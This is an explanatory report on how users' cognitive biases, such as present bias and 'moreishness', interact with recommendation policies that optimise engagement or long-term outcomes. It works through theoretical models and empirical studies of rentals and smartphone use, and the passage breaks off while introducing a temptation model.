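# Human cognitive biases in recommendation systems that optimise long-term user outcomes

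## What is a recommendation policy, and where do users' biases enter it?

A recommendation system is software that chooses which items to show a person from a collection too large for anyone to search. The items might be videos, songs, news stories, products or job advertisements. In most of these systems, a model learns from past behaviour to predict how likely a user is to click, watch or buy each item, and the system shows the items with the highest scores. The system's recommendation policy is the rule it uses to pick the next item, based on its data about the user.

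Every recommendation policy relies on a user model, a set of assumptions about how people choose, respond and change. The model can be elaborate, or it can be just the unstated assumption that people click on what they want. Psychologists and economists have found that this assumption fails in predictable ways. A cognitive bias is a predictable difference between a person's choices or judgements and those the person would endorse on reflection. Because a recommendation system interacts with the same person thousands of times and adjusts to every response, that person's biases can become built into its policy.

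### Recommendation as a sequence of decisions

Engineers usually describe repeated recommendation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choices made one after another. At each step *t*, the system holds a state *s<sub>t</sub>*, which summarises the user so far, and takes an action *a<sub>t</sub>* by showing an item. The user responds, and the system turns the response into a number, the reward *r<sub>t</sub>*. The state then changes and the cycle starts again. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to hold everything about the past that still matters. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2019) models a shopping feed at the retailer JD.com. The state there is the user's browsing history, which records each item, what the user did with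 it, and for how long.

The goal is a policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\rho(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}\,r_t \;\middle|\; \pi\right]$$

A policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards it collects over *T* steps with a user, with each later reward shrunk by one more factor of γ, averaged over all the ways the interaction could go. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the consequences of a recommendation count. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*). At 0.9, a click ten steps from now counts for about 35 per cent of a click now, and at 0.99 for about 90 per cent.

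Designers have to express everything they want through the reward, *r<sub>t</sub>*. Zou and colleagues define it as a weighted sum of the number of clicks, the depth of scrolling, and a constant divided by the time between two visits, so a quicker return gives a higher reward. Designers must also choose the weights, and no term measures whether the user was glad to have visited.

### From the next click to the returning user

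A myopic policy maximises the next reward and ignores later ones. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that learn which actions raise the whole discounted sum of rewards, either by trial and error or from logs of past trials. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020), a review of work at Adobe, illustrates the difference with a car maker's website. A myopic policy offers a discount immediately, and the visitor accepts it or leaves. A policy that plans further ahead starts with a finance offer, then shows a service deal, and offers the discount only after the visitor has returned a few times.

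Suppose 100 visitors under the myopic policy make 100 visits and 10 clicks, while 100 visitors under the longer plan make 300 visits and 24 clicks. The myopic policy gets more clicks per visit (10 per cent against 8 per cent) but fewer clicks per visitor (0.10 against 0.24). Clicks per visit leaves out the policy's effect on the number of visits, because it treats every visit as a new person.

Returning users are one reason firms moved to longer-term objectives. Endless feeds are another, since users can leave at any moment and a click on one item is weak evidence of whether the session will continue. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026), which describes the system at Pinterest, adds that feedback loops based on short-term signals may make recommendations more alike and drive users away over time.

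It is less clear how far the move has gone. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), writing from Google Research in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, said that most practical recommenders of any importance were still myopic and that this significantly reduced users' long-term utility. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, call reinforcement learning in this field largely experimental. Yet Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes live uses at two of the largest platforms. A learned policy at Facebook decides whether to send or drop certain notifications, and another at YouTube helps nominate candidate videos, which a separate model then ranks. These accounts are consistent if reinforcement learning mostly runs small, well-instrumented parts of a few very large systems.

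A policy that optimises long-term outcomes may bring gains for reasons other than its long horizon. One version of the YouTube policy raised watch time by 0.85 per cent over its predecessor, but Rawat notes that the study did not isolate the effect of planning ahead. The improvement may have come from better handling of old logs and of lists of several videos. *RecoMind* (2025) tests the effect more directly by comparing a reinforcement-learning policy with a greedy one-step policy on a video platform with 40 million users. The reinforcement-learning policy raised "long watches", defined as ten seconds or more, by 15.81 per cent and saved videos by 3.69 per cent, with a horizon of a single session. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a far smaller effect on return visits, a 0.021 per cent rise in weekly retention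 on the Chinese short-video service Kuaishou, which it describes as highly significant at the company's scale.

Retention is hard to optimise directly because return visits are rare and delayed, and any single recommendation contributes little to them. Pinterest therefore looked for behaviour within a session that predicts return. Wang and colleagues studied users who had been active on at most one day in each of two weeks, and examined what they did on the day before their activity rose to at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4 per cent of users made this jump. Saving items and following one image deep into related ones predicted it. Clicks and light browsing across many categories were negatively associated with it after the analysts adjusted for how much users had been shown, although the unadjusted association was positive. Pinterest built rewards from the deeper signals,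 and engagement and retention-related measures improved in live tests. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence linking deeper actions to longer sessions, and longer sessions to faster return, is observational.

All of these objectives measure engagement through clicks, watch time, session length or return visits, so someone who opens an app every day but wishes they could stop counts as a success on all of them. For a user, the long-term outcome that matters is how using the system affects them over time, judged by their own interests.

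### Two things that go by the name of bias

Recommendation engineers have for years used the word "bias" mostly to mean ways in which data misrepresent the world. De Pasquale and colleagues describe three examples. In exposure bias, users can respond only to items they have seen, so a lack of response may mean that they didn't know about an item, not that they disliked it. In position bias, users pay more attention to items at the top of a list, whatever their merit. In popularity bias, early attention brings a creator more exposure, which brings more attention.

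Suppose a platform spent a month showing every item to random users in random positions. This would largely remove these statistical biases (exposure, position and popularity) from its records, but cognitive biases would still affect them. For example, a user who watched clips until two in the morning and regretted it would still be recorded as a keen viewer.

Some phenomena are classified as both cognitive biases and data biases. Schedl, Lesota and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Cognitive Biases in the Recommendation Ecosystem*, treat position bias as a form of the primacy and recency effects, the human tendency to favour what comes first or last. They also classify conformity, the pull of other people's ratings, as cognitive, while De Pasquale and colleagues classify it as a data bias. Both classifications are right, since users' cognitive biases distort the logged data. But correcting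 the data does not remove the biases from users. YouTube's correction, for example, reweights each recorded choice by how likely the old system was to offer that video. This corrects for the old system showing some videos more than others, but does not address why people watched them.

Five cognitive biases recur in work on recommendation:

- Present bias is extra weight on what happens now, which leads people to reverse their own earlier plans.
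- Mere exposure is the growth of liking for something through repeated contact alone.
- Anchoring is the pull of the first piece of information on later judgements, as when an expensive first item makes an overpriced second one look cheap.
- Confirmation bias is the tendency to attend to what supports an existing opinion and to discount the rest.
- The peak-end rule concerns memory: people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its ending, and give little weight to how long it lasted.

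A system can trigger anchoring by reordering a list, without knowing anything about the user, but it needs some record of what the user already believes to exploit confirmation bias. This difference matters in practice, though Theocharous and colleagues put both biases under one heading.

### Present bias in numbers

Present bias has the most exact mathematical form of the five. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) describes it as a tendency to find present costs and benefits more salient than future ones. The usual formula, which *Temptation* (2024) credits to the economist David Laibson, gives the value of a stream of experiences as seen at time *t*:

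$$U_t = u(x_t)+\beta\sum_{\tau\ge 1}\delta^{\tau}u(x_{t+\tau})$$

The first term is current utility. The sum adds up later utility, which δ shrinks more with each period of delay. The factor β then reduces all later utility by the same proportion. The formula describes present bias when β is below 1 and is ordinary discounting when β = 1. *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (2017) sets δ to 1 to study β alone, and this report does the same here.

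Suppose a user with β = 0.5 is considering a late-night video that is worth 5 while it plays and costs 8 in tiredness the next day. If asked a day ahead, the user halves both the pleasure and the cost, because both lie in the future. The video is then worth 0.5 × (5 − 8) = −1.5, and the user declines. If offered the video at the moment of viewing, the user counts the pleasure in full but still halves the cost. The video is then worth 5 − 0.5 × 8 = +1, and the user accepts. With a cost of 8, the same reversal happens for any video worth between 4 and 8.

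Ordinary impatience cannot produce this reversal. With β = 1 and any δ above zero, the value a day ahead is δ(5 − 8δ) and the value in the moment is 5 − 8δ, so the two always have the same sign. Theocharous and colleagues define the related idea of hyperbolic discounting as a preference for immediate payoffs over later ones. That definition is too broad here, because the reversal indicates the bias, and a user who simply prefers sooner to later can stick to a plan.

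The user's β and the policy's γ are easy to confuse because both discount the future, but β belongs to the user and γ to the policy. A platform that earns a reward for each view will do better by offering the video at midnight than by asking at noon whether to queue it, even if γ is close to 1. The user's 8 units of tiredness affect the platform's total reward only if they change the user's behaviour, for example by causing a missed visit.

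### Four points of entry

Bias gets into this machinery at four places, and a remedy at one of them can leave the others as they were.

The training data come from past choices. If the midnight viewer accepts the video, the log records it as one this user likes, and the model will score similar videos higher. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a loop in which the system determines what people see, their reactions become new training data, and small distortions compound. The log usually doesn't contain the refusal that the user would have given at noon, because the system didn't offer the video then.

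When a user chooses, biases make the response depend on how an item is presented as well as on the item itself. Theocharous and colleagues give the example of a five-dollar object that looks cheap beside an eleven-dollar one and expensive beside a one-dollar one. They also describe the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior third option reverses a buyer's preference between the other two. The reward for showing an item therefore depends on the order in which items are shown, when they are shown, and what else is shown with them. A user model that ignores these factors will attribute the whole response to the user's taste.

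Then there is the change in the user. De Pasquale and colleagues write it as

$$x^{u}_{t+1}=f^{u}(x^{u}_{t},\,y^{r}_{t})$$

where *x<sup>u</sup>* is the user's internal state, *y<sup>r</sup>* is what the recommender shows, and *f<sup>u</sup>* is the rule by which one leads to the next. Mere exposure belongs in *f<sup>u</sup>*: show a singer often enough and liking may follow. So does confirmation bias, if a user absorbs the congenial items in a mixed feed and lets the others pass. A myopic policy causes such changes without counting them. A policy with a long horizon counts them in its sum, so preference shift, a change in what a user wants that the recommendations themselves cause, becomes something it can profit from.

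Finally, users' biases enter through the measure of success. Platforms generally judge a policy by what users do under it, which assumes that people's choices show what they want (revealed preference). Zou and colleagues make this assumption openly, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often and that the gap between visits therefore reflects satisfaction. *RecoMind* likewise treats more watching as more satisfaction. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) disputes the assumption with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. The same inference might well have been correct for salad. The paper models the user as having an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. In this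 model, even a platform that wants only the user's good can misjudge what the user wants if it relies on behaviour.

This last error is the hardest to catch from inside a company. A live experiment would expose faulty training data if it measured the right thing, but if it also measures behaviour, the mistake will look like a success. A randomised test on 40 million people can establish beyond reasonable doubt that a policy makes people watch more, but not whether they wanted to. Asking them afterwards only partly helps because, under the peak-end rule, viewers may rate a long, mostly dull session favourably if the final video was good.

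### Biases that a system might put to use

Schedl and colleagues claim that some cognitive biases can be beneficial when a system takes account of them, and they object to treating every bias as a defect. Their evidence is preliminary. In a survey about the "Ikea effect", the extra value people place on things they helped to make, 48 of 88 respondents who both made and played music playlists said that they played their own more often than other people's, and 18 said the opposite. The Ikea effect may explain this result, but so may people filling their playlists with songs they already like.

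Schedl and colleagues also found that Finnish artists made 2.3 per cent of the tracks in their listening sample but received 17 per cent of Finnish users' listening. They class this as cultural homophily, a tendency to favour people like oneself. Most Finnish listeners would presumably endorse this preference on reflection, in which case it is a taste the system should serve. Part of the disagreement about good and bad biases comes from definitions. Schedl and colleagues define biases as deviations from rationality and objectivity, a definition that covers more than the choices people would themselves disown.

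Theocharous and colleagues consider a stronger kind of case, in which a bias works against the person and the system uses that bias to help. For example, an investor who buys only familiar shares holds too narrow a portfolio. A system that models this bias could make a diversified portfolio feel familiar by mentioning friends who hold similar ones. The researchers hope for techniques that benefit both the marketer and the consumer. The investor gains if diversification suits her, but mentioning her friends would also make a poor fund feel familiar.

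## Why can a platform that means well still serve its users badly?

Kleinberg and colleagues study a well-meaning platform that does not know its users' biases, unlike the system faced by the investor with the narrow portfolio. They deliberately exclude advertising revenue from the platform's decisions, so any harm in the model must come from a mistaken picture of the user rather than from greed.

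### Two decision-makers in one session

Kleinberg and colleagues call the user's impulsive self system 1 and her forward-looking self system 2. System 1 reacts only to the item on the screen. The researchers treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones, although whether those preferences should always take priority is a separate ethical question.

After each item, system 1 responds first. If the item appealed to it, the user goes on to the next item automatically, whatever system 2 would have preferred. If the item left system 1 cold, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app in the first place. Four quantities describe what happens:

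- Item value, *v*, is what an average item is worth to system 2 while it still wants more.
- Span, *q*, is the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- Moreishness, *p*, is the probability that an item makes system 1 go on to the next one regardless of system 2. The word comes from snacks such as crisps, where each one invites another.
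- The outside option, *W*, is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time that one item takes, for example by sleeping or working.

Every session splits into two parts at the moment system 2 loses interest. Until then, the user wants the items. Her interest ends with probability 1 − *q* after each item, so the wanted part lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, just as a die takes six rolls on average to produce a six. Each item has a net value to her of *v* − *W*, so the wanted part is worth (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) on average.

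She may not be able to leave at that point. With probability *p*, the last wanted item has caught system 1, and she watches one more. With probability *p* again, that item leads to another. The expected number of unwanted items is therefore *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + …, which adds up to *p*/(1 − *p*). Each brings her nothing and costs *W*. Putting the two parts together gives:

$$\text{expected utility}=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

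$$\text{expected session length}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The user's System 2 foresees all this, so she opens the app only if the expected utility is not negative. Otherwise she stays away, and both quantities are zero.

Unwanted items lower the user's utility but lengthen the session. If moreishness, *p*, were zero, a longer span would mean both a longer session and a happier user, and the platform could reasonably infer satisfaction from behaviour. When *p* is above zero, a longer session can accompany either higher or lower utility. For example, let *W* = 1 and *v* = 2. A feed with a span of 0.95 and no moreishness produces sessions of 20 items, worth 20 to the user. A feed with a span of 0.9 and a moreishness of 10/11 also produces sessions of 20 items, but they are worth 0 to the user.

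The platform sees 20 in both cases, as would anyone else with only behavioural data. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a browser plug-in that re-ranks a feed on the user's behalf. Even if its developer had no stake in the platform, the plug-in would still promote whatever content held people longest.

### A feed that becomes more moreish

Suppose *W* = 1, *v* = 2 and *q* = 0.9, and the platform's engineers keep making changes to the feed that happen to affect only its moreishness. They test each version and keep it if sessions get longer. The wanted part of the session always lasts 10 items and is worth 10. The third column of the table shows this case, and the fourth shows a case in which moreish items are also better.

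| Moreishness *p* | Session length | Utility if *v* stays at 2 | Utility if *v* = 2 + 0.4*p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 10/11 (about 0.909) | 20 | 0 | 3.6 |
| about 0.932 | 23.7 (or 0, if *v* stays at 2) | user has quit | 0 |

While *v* stays at 2, each item added to the session leaves the user one unit worse off. Sessions double from 10 items to 20, and every test looks like a success. At *p* = 10/11, ten unwanted items cancel out ten wanted ones. Any further increase in *p* makes a visit worse than not visiting, so the user stops opening the app and session length falls from 20 to zero in one step.

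Session length rises with moreishness, *p*, as long as the user turns up, and she turns up as long as her expected utility is not below zero. The longest session she will accept therefore gives her zero expected utility. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this for any starting span and any item value above *W*, provided that only *p* changes.

A platform that reaches this maximum can also lose her after a small change in her circumstances. If her outside option improves by 5 per cent, perhaps because of better weather, a visit is worth about −1 and she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and note that the people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users. The model explains this without assuming that her preferences changed, because her visits had been losing value for a long time. The platform could not detect that decline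 from session length.

A longer planning horizon would help only a little. A policy that counted a whole year of visits would avoid going past 10/11, because the platform would lose all the user's later sessions if she left. But this user returns just as reliably when a visit is worth 1 as when it is worth 10, so counting return visits would not make the policy stop any earlier. This result depends on her decision to visit being all-or-nothing. If users had varied outside options, those with the best alternatives would leave first, which would give the platform some warning.

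### When moreishness comes with value

A good feed can have some moreishness. A series that viewers cannot stop watching may hold them partly because it is good. In the table's last column, item value rises with moreishness, and utility becomes 10 + 4*p* − *p*/(1 − *p*).

Better items add 4 units of utility per unit of *p*. The loss from unwanted items grows faster and faster, with a slope of 1/(1 − *p*)². The two rates are equal at *p* = 0.5, where the user's utility peaks at 11. Beyond this point, further increases in *p* take away more utility through the items she can't stop watching than they add through the ones she wants. At *p* = 0.75, her utility is back to its level at *p* = 0. Engagement keeps rising until *p* reaches about 0.93, where sessions last 23.7 items and her utility is zero.

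With these numbers, some moreishness is good for the user only because item value rises fast enough as moreishness increases. If item value rose by less than 0.1 per unit of *p*, the best feed for her would have no moreishness.

In the first two rows of the table, as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, sessions lengthen from 10 items to 11 on both paths, but the user loses a unit of utility on one path and gains a unit on the other. Item value does not appear in the formula for session length, so measuring session length more precisely, or on more people, would not tell the platform which case it is in. It would need other evidence, such as users' own reports.

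### The content manifold

A platform can adjust features such as an item's topic, its length, or how many friends have liked it, but it can't adjust moreishness directly. Each selection of features produces a feed with some level of value, span and moreishness, and the platform doesn't know these levels. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "content manifold" for the set of all combinations of the three that the platform can reach. The manifold describes the feeds the platform could serve by their effect on the user rather than by what is in them.

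Whether optimising for engagement harms users depends on the range of content the platform can choose from. Similarly, a party host who keeps refilling the bowl that empties fastest does little damage if every bowl holds salad, but if they all hold snacks, the host ends up serving the one that guests find hardest to stop eating.

Their theorem shows that if the most engaging feed is not the best one for the user, it is either more moreish than the best feed or has a longer span and a lower item value. The second possibility involves no loss of self-control. Suppose someone wants to fix a tap, and neither of two possible feeds is moreish (*p* = 0). Good, compact tutorials with *v* = 3 and *q* = 0.8 would hold her for 5 items and be worth 10 to her, net of her alternatives. Padded ones with *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9 would hold her for 10 items and be worth 5. She stays willingly because each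 padded instalment still beats her alternatives. The platform concludes that she likes padding, and removing every addictive trick from the feed would not correct this mistake.

A companion theorem shows that engagement is a safe guide when no available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. It also gives an upper bound on the user's loss. For example, if moreishness never exceeds 0.1, all item values lie within 0.1 of 2, and the best feed for the user would last 10 items, then she loses at most about 2.2 units when the platform maximises engagement. Differences in item value account for 2.0 of that bound and moreishness for only 0.2, so even a platform with hardly any moreish content needs to know whether some of its items are much better than others.

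Platforms can also blend sources by drawing items from them at random. The feed's value, span and moreishness are then the weighted averages of the sources', but the feed can produce less harm than their average. A source with a moreishness of 0.8 produces 4 unwanted items per session, and a source at 0.2 produces 0.25. An equal blend has a moreishness of 0.5 and produces 1, less than half the average of the two, because a run of unwanted viewing ends as soon as a dull item comes up and system 2 chooses to leave.

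### Autoplay, breaks and menus

Autoplay starts the next item without waiting for a decision. In the model, this raises moreishness (*p*) because system 2 gets fewer chances to regain control. The harm depends on how moreish the content already is. Raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about 0.14 unwanted items to a session, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 5. A design team that tests autoplay on science lectures therefore learns very little about its effect on celebrity gossip.

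Enforced breaks have the opposite effect. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break as another item in the feed, with low moreishness and low value. Its span is high because a pause is unlikely to satisfy a user's wish for content. In the feed with *p* = 0.9, sessions last 19 items and give the user a utility of 1. Suppose the platform replaces a random tenth of the items with breaks that take as long as an ordinary item, have no value or moreishness, and leave the user's interest intact. Under the blending rule, moreishness falls to 0.81 and item value to 1.8, while span rises to 0.91. Sessions shorten to 15.4 items, and the user's utility rises to 4.6.

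The same breaks would lower utility from 10 to 8.9 in a feed with no moreishness, because they would waste the time of someone who was already free to leave. A platform can therefore judge whether breaks are good for people only in the context of a particular feed.

System 1 can still make the choice when a platform switches autoplay off and lets people choose from a menu. Kleinberg and colleagues extend the model to cover this case. Having to choose interrupts system 1, but the thumbnails can trigger it again. The user scans the options in random order and takes the first one that appeals to system 1. If none does, system 2 picks the best option or leaves.

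If each thumbnail has a 20 per cent chance of attracting system 1, a menu of five has a 67 per cent chance of doing so and a menu of ten has an 89 per cent chance. A longer menu gives system 2 better options but makes it less likely that system 2 will do the choosing. The menu that maximises engagement therefore tends to be longer than the one that is best for the user, though not always. A user who knows that a long menu may keep her longer than she wants can demand more from an item before she stays, and the researchers construct a case in which the longer menu gives her more utility and less consumption.

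Sharing removes the remaining safeguard, the user's decision to visit. At a moreishness of 0.95, with the other numbers as before, a session would leave the user 9 units worse off overall, so she would choose not to open the app. But a clip that a friend embeds in a message on another service can start the session without a decision by system 2.

### How much depends on the assumptions

All of this is theory. Kleinberg and colleagues leave it to later research to measure the value, span and moreishness of real platforms, and the numbers above illustrate the mechanism rather than describe any actual feed.

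The model treats items as independent draws from one fixed pool, and the platform never updates the feed during a session. The researchers argue that even an overlong session uses up a tiny part of the eligible content, so later items are much like earlier ones. This is reasonable for a large, fixed catalogue but weaker for a feed that reacts to each view, where lingering on a few items could make the next ones more moreish. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) lets items differ, so a user who turns down a tempting item also discourages the algorithm from showing more like it, though she gives up whatever enjoyment it would have given her.

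The way interest runs out has a limited effect on the results. In the main model it stops suddenly, at random. In an alternative version it fades by a fixed proportion with every item. With *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and a fade of a tenth per item, a user who faces no moreishness stays for 7 items. At *p* = 0.8, she tries to leave after only 4 because she expects to overshoot, and the average session lasts 8. She gives up on the platform at the same moreishness as in the main model, 10/11. The difference is that, as moreishness increases towards that level, engagement rises in stretches, with a small drop wherever she decides to aim for an earlier exit. A careful platform might notice the drops, but it could just as easily take them for noise.

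Of the model's assumptions, foresight protects the user most. She need not know *p*, *q* or *v*, but she must have a sound estimate of what a visit is worth. Kleinberg and colleagues do not include a naive user who believes that she will leave when she has had enough. Such a user would expect to gain 10 from every visit, whatever the moreishness, and would never quit. At *p* = 0.95 she would lose 9 per visit, and at *p* = 0.99 she would lose 89. The platform could keep increasing moreishness without losing her, so she would end up worse off than the users with foresight, who end up with nothing.

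Most people are presumably somewhere between these extremes. Regular users have plenty of experience to help them estimate the value of a visit, though the peak-end rule may distort their memories of it.

The user in the model also never changes. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that addiction involves more than moreishness, because past consumption of an addictive substance alters how a person feels later, both with it and without it. A platform could also make a user's alternatives worse. Suppose that a year of heavy use leads someone to neglect her friends, and her outside option falls from 1 to 0.8. At *p* = 10/11, the formula now gives a visit a utility of 4, up from 0. The feed has not improved, but the platform scores better on a measure of benefit relative to the outside option because her alternatives have become worse.

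### The same gap without a divided user

Engagement and utility can diverge even when users have no inner conflict. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) also starts with a platform that would like to maximise utility but finds it hard to measure, so it optimises engagement instead. The user in this model has no system 1, and on each visit she takes the best item shown, or her outside option if that is better. Most users prefer popular content and a minority prefers niche content, but at first the platform doesn't know which users are which.

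Suppose the outside option is worth 1 to every user and a popular item is worth 2. A niche item is worth 10 to one user in five and nothing to the rest. If the platform shows one item at a time, users click the popular item on every visit and the niche item on a fifth of visits, so a ranking by clicks shows everyone the popular item. Users who would prefer the niche item still click the popular one, because 2 is better than 1. The platform counts them as satisfied, although each misses 8 units of value on every visit. They are behaving rationally, but a click records only that the item was better than their alternatives, not how much better.

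Besbes and colleagues propose starting with a mix of popular and niche items. Showing several items at once limits the harm of this experiment, since a user who dislikes the niche item can still pick the popular one, and the platform can identify niche enthusiasts from their choices. As the platform gives more weight to the future, this policy comes close to the best possible utility and the best possible engagement at the same time. Here a longer planning horizon does help the user, because the problem is that the platform doesn't know her tastes, and it can learn them from her choices.

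*Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2026) models a rational user with no inner conflict and a platform with no goodwill toward her. The user wants information, either to make a decision or for its own sake. She can absorb only a limited amount at a time, waiting leaves her worse off, and she can leave whenever she likes. The platform profits from her attention and chooses what information to send. It has a reason to withhold information, since a user who learns what she came for will leave.

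Hébert and Zhong (2022), in an earlier version of the paper, work through a simple case. The user must choose between two actions, with no idea at first which is better. She gains 1 if she is right, loses 1 if she is wrong, and loses 2 for each unit of time she spends. Because her attention is limited, signals can be frequent and rough or rare and precise. If she could design the signal herself, she would choose one that is right about 73 per cent of the time and takes 0.11 units of time to arrive on average, giving her an expected gain of about 0.24. The platform does better with a signal that is right about 92 per cent of the time and takes 0.40 units to arrive, because it holds her attention more than three times as long. Her expected gain falls to 0.02, but she still waits for the signal because this is better than guessing.

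A user waiting for a signal does not lose patience halfway, because she learns nothing until it arrives, so waiting is still worth as much as it was at the start. The platform can make signals rarer and more precise until her gain is zero. Hébert and Zhong call this strategy dilution and show that it is optimal for the platform over a much wider range of ways to release information. It leaves the user no better off than if she had received no information, even though she could have left at any time. The platform earns just as much when it can change its plan along the way, so it does not need to commit to one in advance.

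What the platform shows the user while she waits depends on how it earns money. If all attention is equally profitable, as when advertisements appear in proportion to content, the platform shows her narrow and deep material on the subject she cares about, and she leaves with more extreme beliefs than she would have chosen to acquire. Hébert and Zhong connect this to "rabbit holes". If the platform earns money only from attention to irrelevant material, as when advertisers pay by the click, then under a standard measure of information the user gets exactly the useful information she would have picked for herself, mixed with sponsored noise she can't separate from it.

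These results assume that the platform knows the user's preferences perfectly and controls everything she learns, which no real company does. They also assume that a single item can abruptly change her mind. In an example where beliefs can shift only gradually, Hébert and Zhong find that the user gets the outcome that is best for her. The pessimistic results therefore fit a platform that serves breaking news or product reviews better than one that teaches a language.

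Long sessions that users say they gain little from are consistent with all of these models, but the right remedy depends on the model. An enforced break helps a user whom system 1 kept in the session, because it gives control back to system 2. It doesn't help Hébert and Zhong's user, who was in control all along and would choose to keep waiting, or the niche enthusiast, who has never seen the item she would love. Charging for subscriptions instead of selling attention could remove a platform's motive to dilute information. But the platform in the two-self model never had that motive, and it would keep lengthening sessions because it believes this benefits its users.

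## How much do people consume against their own judgement?

A platform that lengthens sessions because it believes this helps its users is mistaken only if people consume more than they would choose to. People who debate this tend to merge three claims: that people have self-control problems with media, that ranking by engagement makes those problems worse, and that the resulting overuse lowers wellbeing. Each claim can be true without the next. People can keep putting off the documentaries they meant to watch with no algorithm involved, and someone who spends an hour too long on Instagram every day may still be better off than without it. There is strong evidence of self-control problems but only indirect evidence that ranking worsens them, and trials that restrict use find small average effects on wellbeing.

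### Films chosen for later and films watched tonight

*Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) looks for present bias in the records of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Each customer kept an ordered list of films, and whenever a disc came back, Quickflix posted the next available film on the list. Customers on the most popular plan paid a flat monthly fee, held three discs at a time and paid no late fees. This system separated choosing films for later, by adding them to the list, from choosing which disc at home to watch now. The data cover 4,474 customers on the most popular plan and 101,545 rentals over four months of 2006.

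People add films to the list for some future evening, but they pick a disc from the shelf to watch tonight. If they are present-biased, they would tend to list worthy films and then leave them on the shelf. In a test of this prediction, 145 American volunteers rated films for long-term value ("should") and short-term pleasure ("want"), and each film's score was the first rating minus the second. Quickflix stocked 500 of the rated films. A regression on genre, age, classification and similar features extended the scores to all 17,258 titles in its catalogue.

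When two films' scores differed by one standard deviation (a unit of typical spread), the same customer kept the higher-scoring film about 2 per cent longer. The model predicts that a customer will keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 war documentary near the top of the scale, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*, which is near the bottom. Milkman and colleagues also examined 11,964 pairs of films that customers had rented one after the other, with the first ranked higher on their list. Customers returned the second film before the first in 13.3 per cent of pairs when the first was the worthier one, and in 11.3 per cent when it was not.

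These effects are small. When the researchers analysed customers individually, 55 per cent held worthier films longer, compared with about half expected by chance. The true effect on viewing order may be larger, because in many pairs the customer must have watched the first film before the second arrived, and so could not have reversed the order. However, the scores reflect which films American volunteers thought worthy, not which films each customer thought worthy. A return date also doesn't show that anyone watched the film. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) mention in *Recommendation and Temptation* that one of them kept *Lawrence of Arabia* for four months and sent it back unwatched.

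Keeping a serious film until one is in the mood for it could also be sensible. Milkman and colleagues reply that customers would then have no reason to change with experience, yet the extra time they held serious films shrank by over a third for each standard deviation of additional rentals. This supports their case but does not settle it, because experienced renters may have become better at predicting their moods. In a separate survey of 121 people with rental experience, 64.5 per cent said they had watched films out of order because the lighter one was more appealing at the time, but 31.4 per cent said they were saving the serious one for the right mood.

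### What a payment and a time limit reveal

The rental data show that people's choices differ from their plans, but not how much people would cut back if they could keep to those plans. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) estimates this for smartphones with a randomised experiment. In 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not hint at the topic, and participants installed an app that recorded their screen time. The researchers tracked Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which the 1,933 people in the final analysis spent an average of 153 minutes a day.

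A randomly chosen quarter of participants could earn $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Independently of this, 60 per cent could set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and most participants could not override a limit immediately. Participants were not paid for setting limits. Someone who expects to follow her own plans has no use for such limits, so setting them voluntarily is evidence that a person expects to break her plans.

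About 89 per cent of people offered the limit-setting tool set limits that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78 per cent still had such limits more than three weeks after the last survey. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

The payment had a larger effect, cutting use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. In the three weeks after it ended, the paid group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the following three weeks 12 minutes less. Using the apps less for a while evidently made it easier to keep using them less, an effect economists call habit formation. Habits are not necessarily harmful, but they can prolong the effects of a lapse in self-control.

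### From 22 minutes to 31 per cent

Allcott and colleagues combine the two treatments in a model where a person plans to use an app for the time *x* that gives her the greatest utility, *u*(*x*), but in the moment chooses as if she were maximising

$$u(x)+\gamma x$$

Here γ is temptation, measured in dollars per hour, and acts like a subsidy that applies only at the moment of use. This formula differs from the β model of present bias used earlier, but it makes similar predictions and is easier to estimate for a single tempting good.

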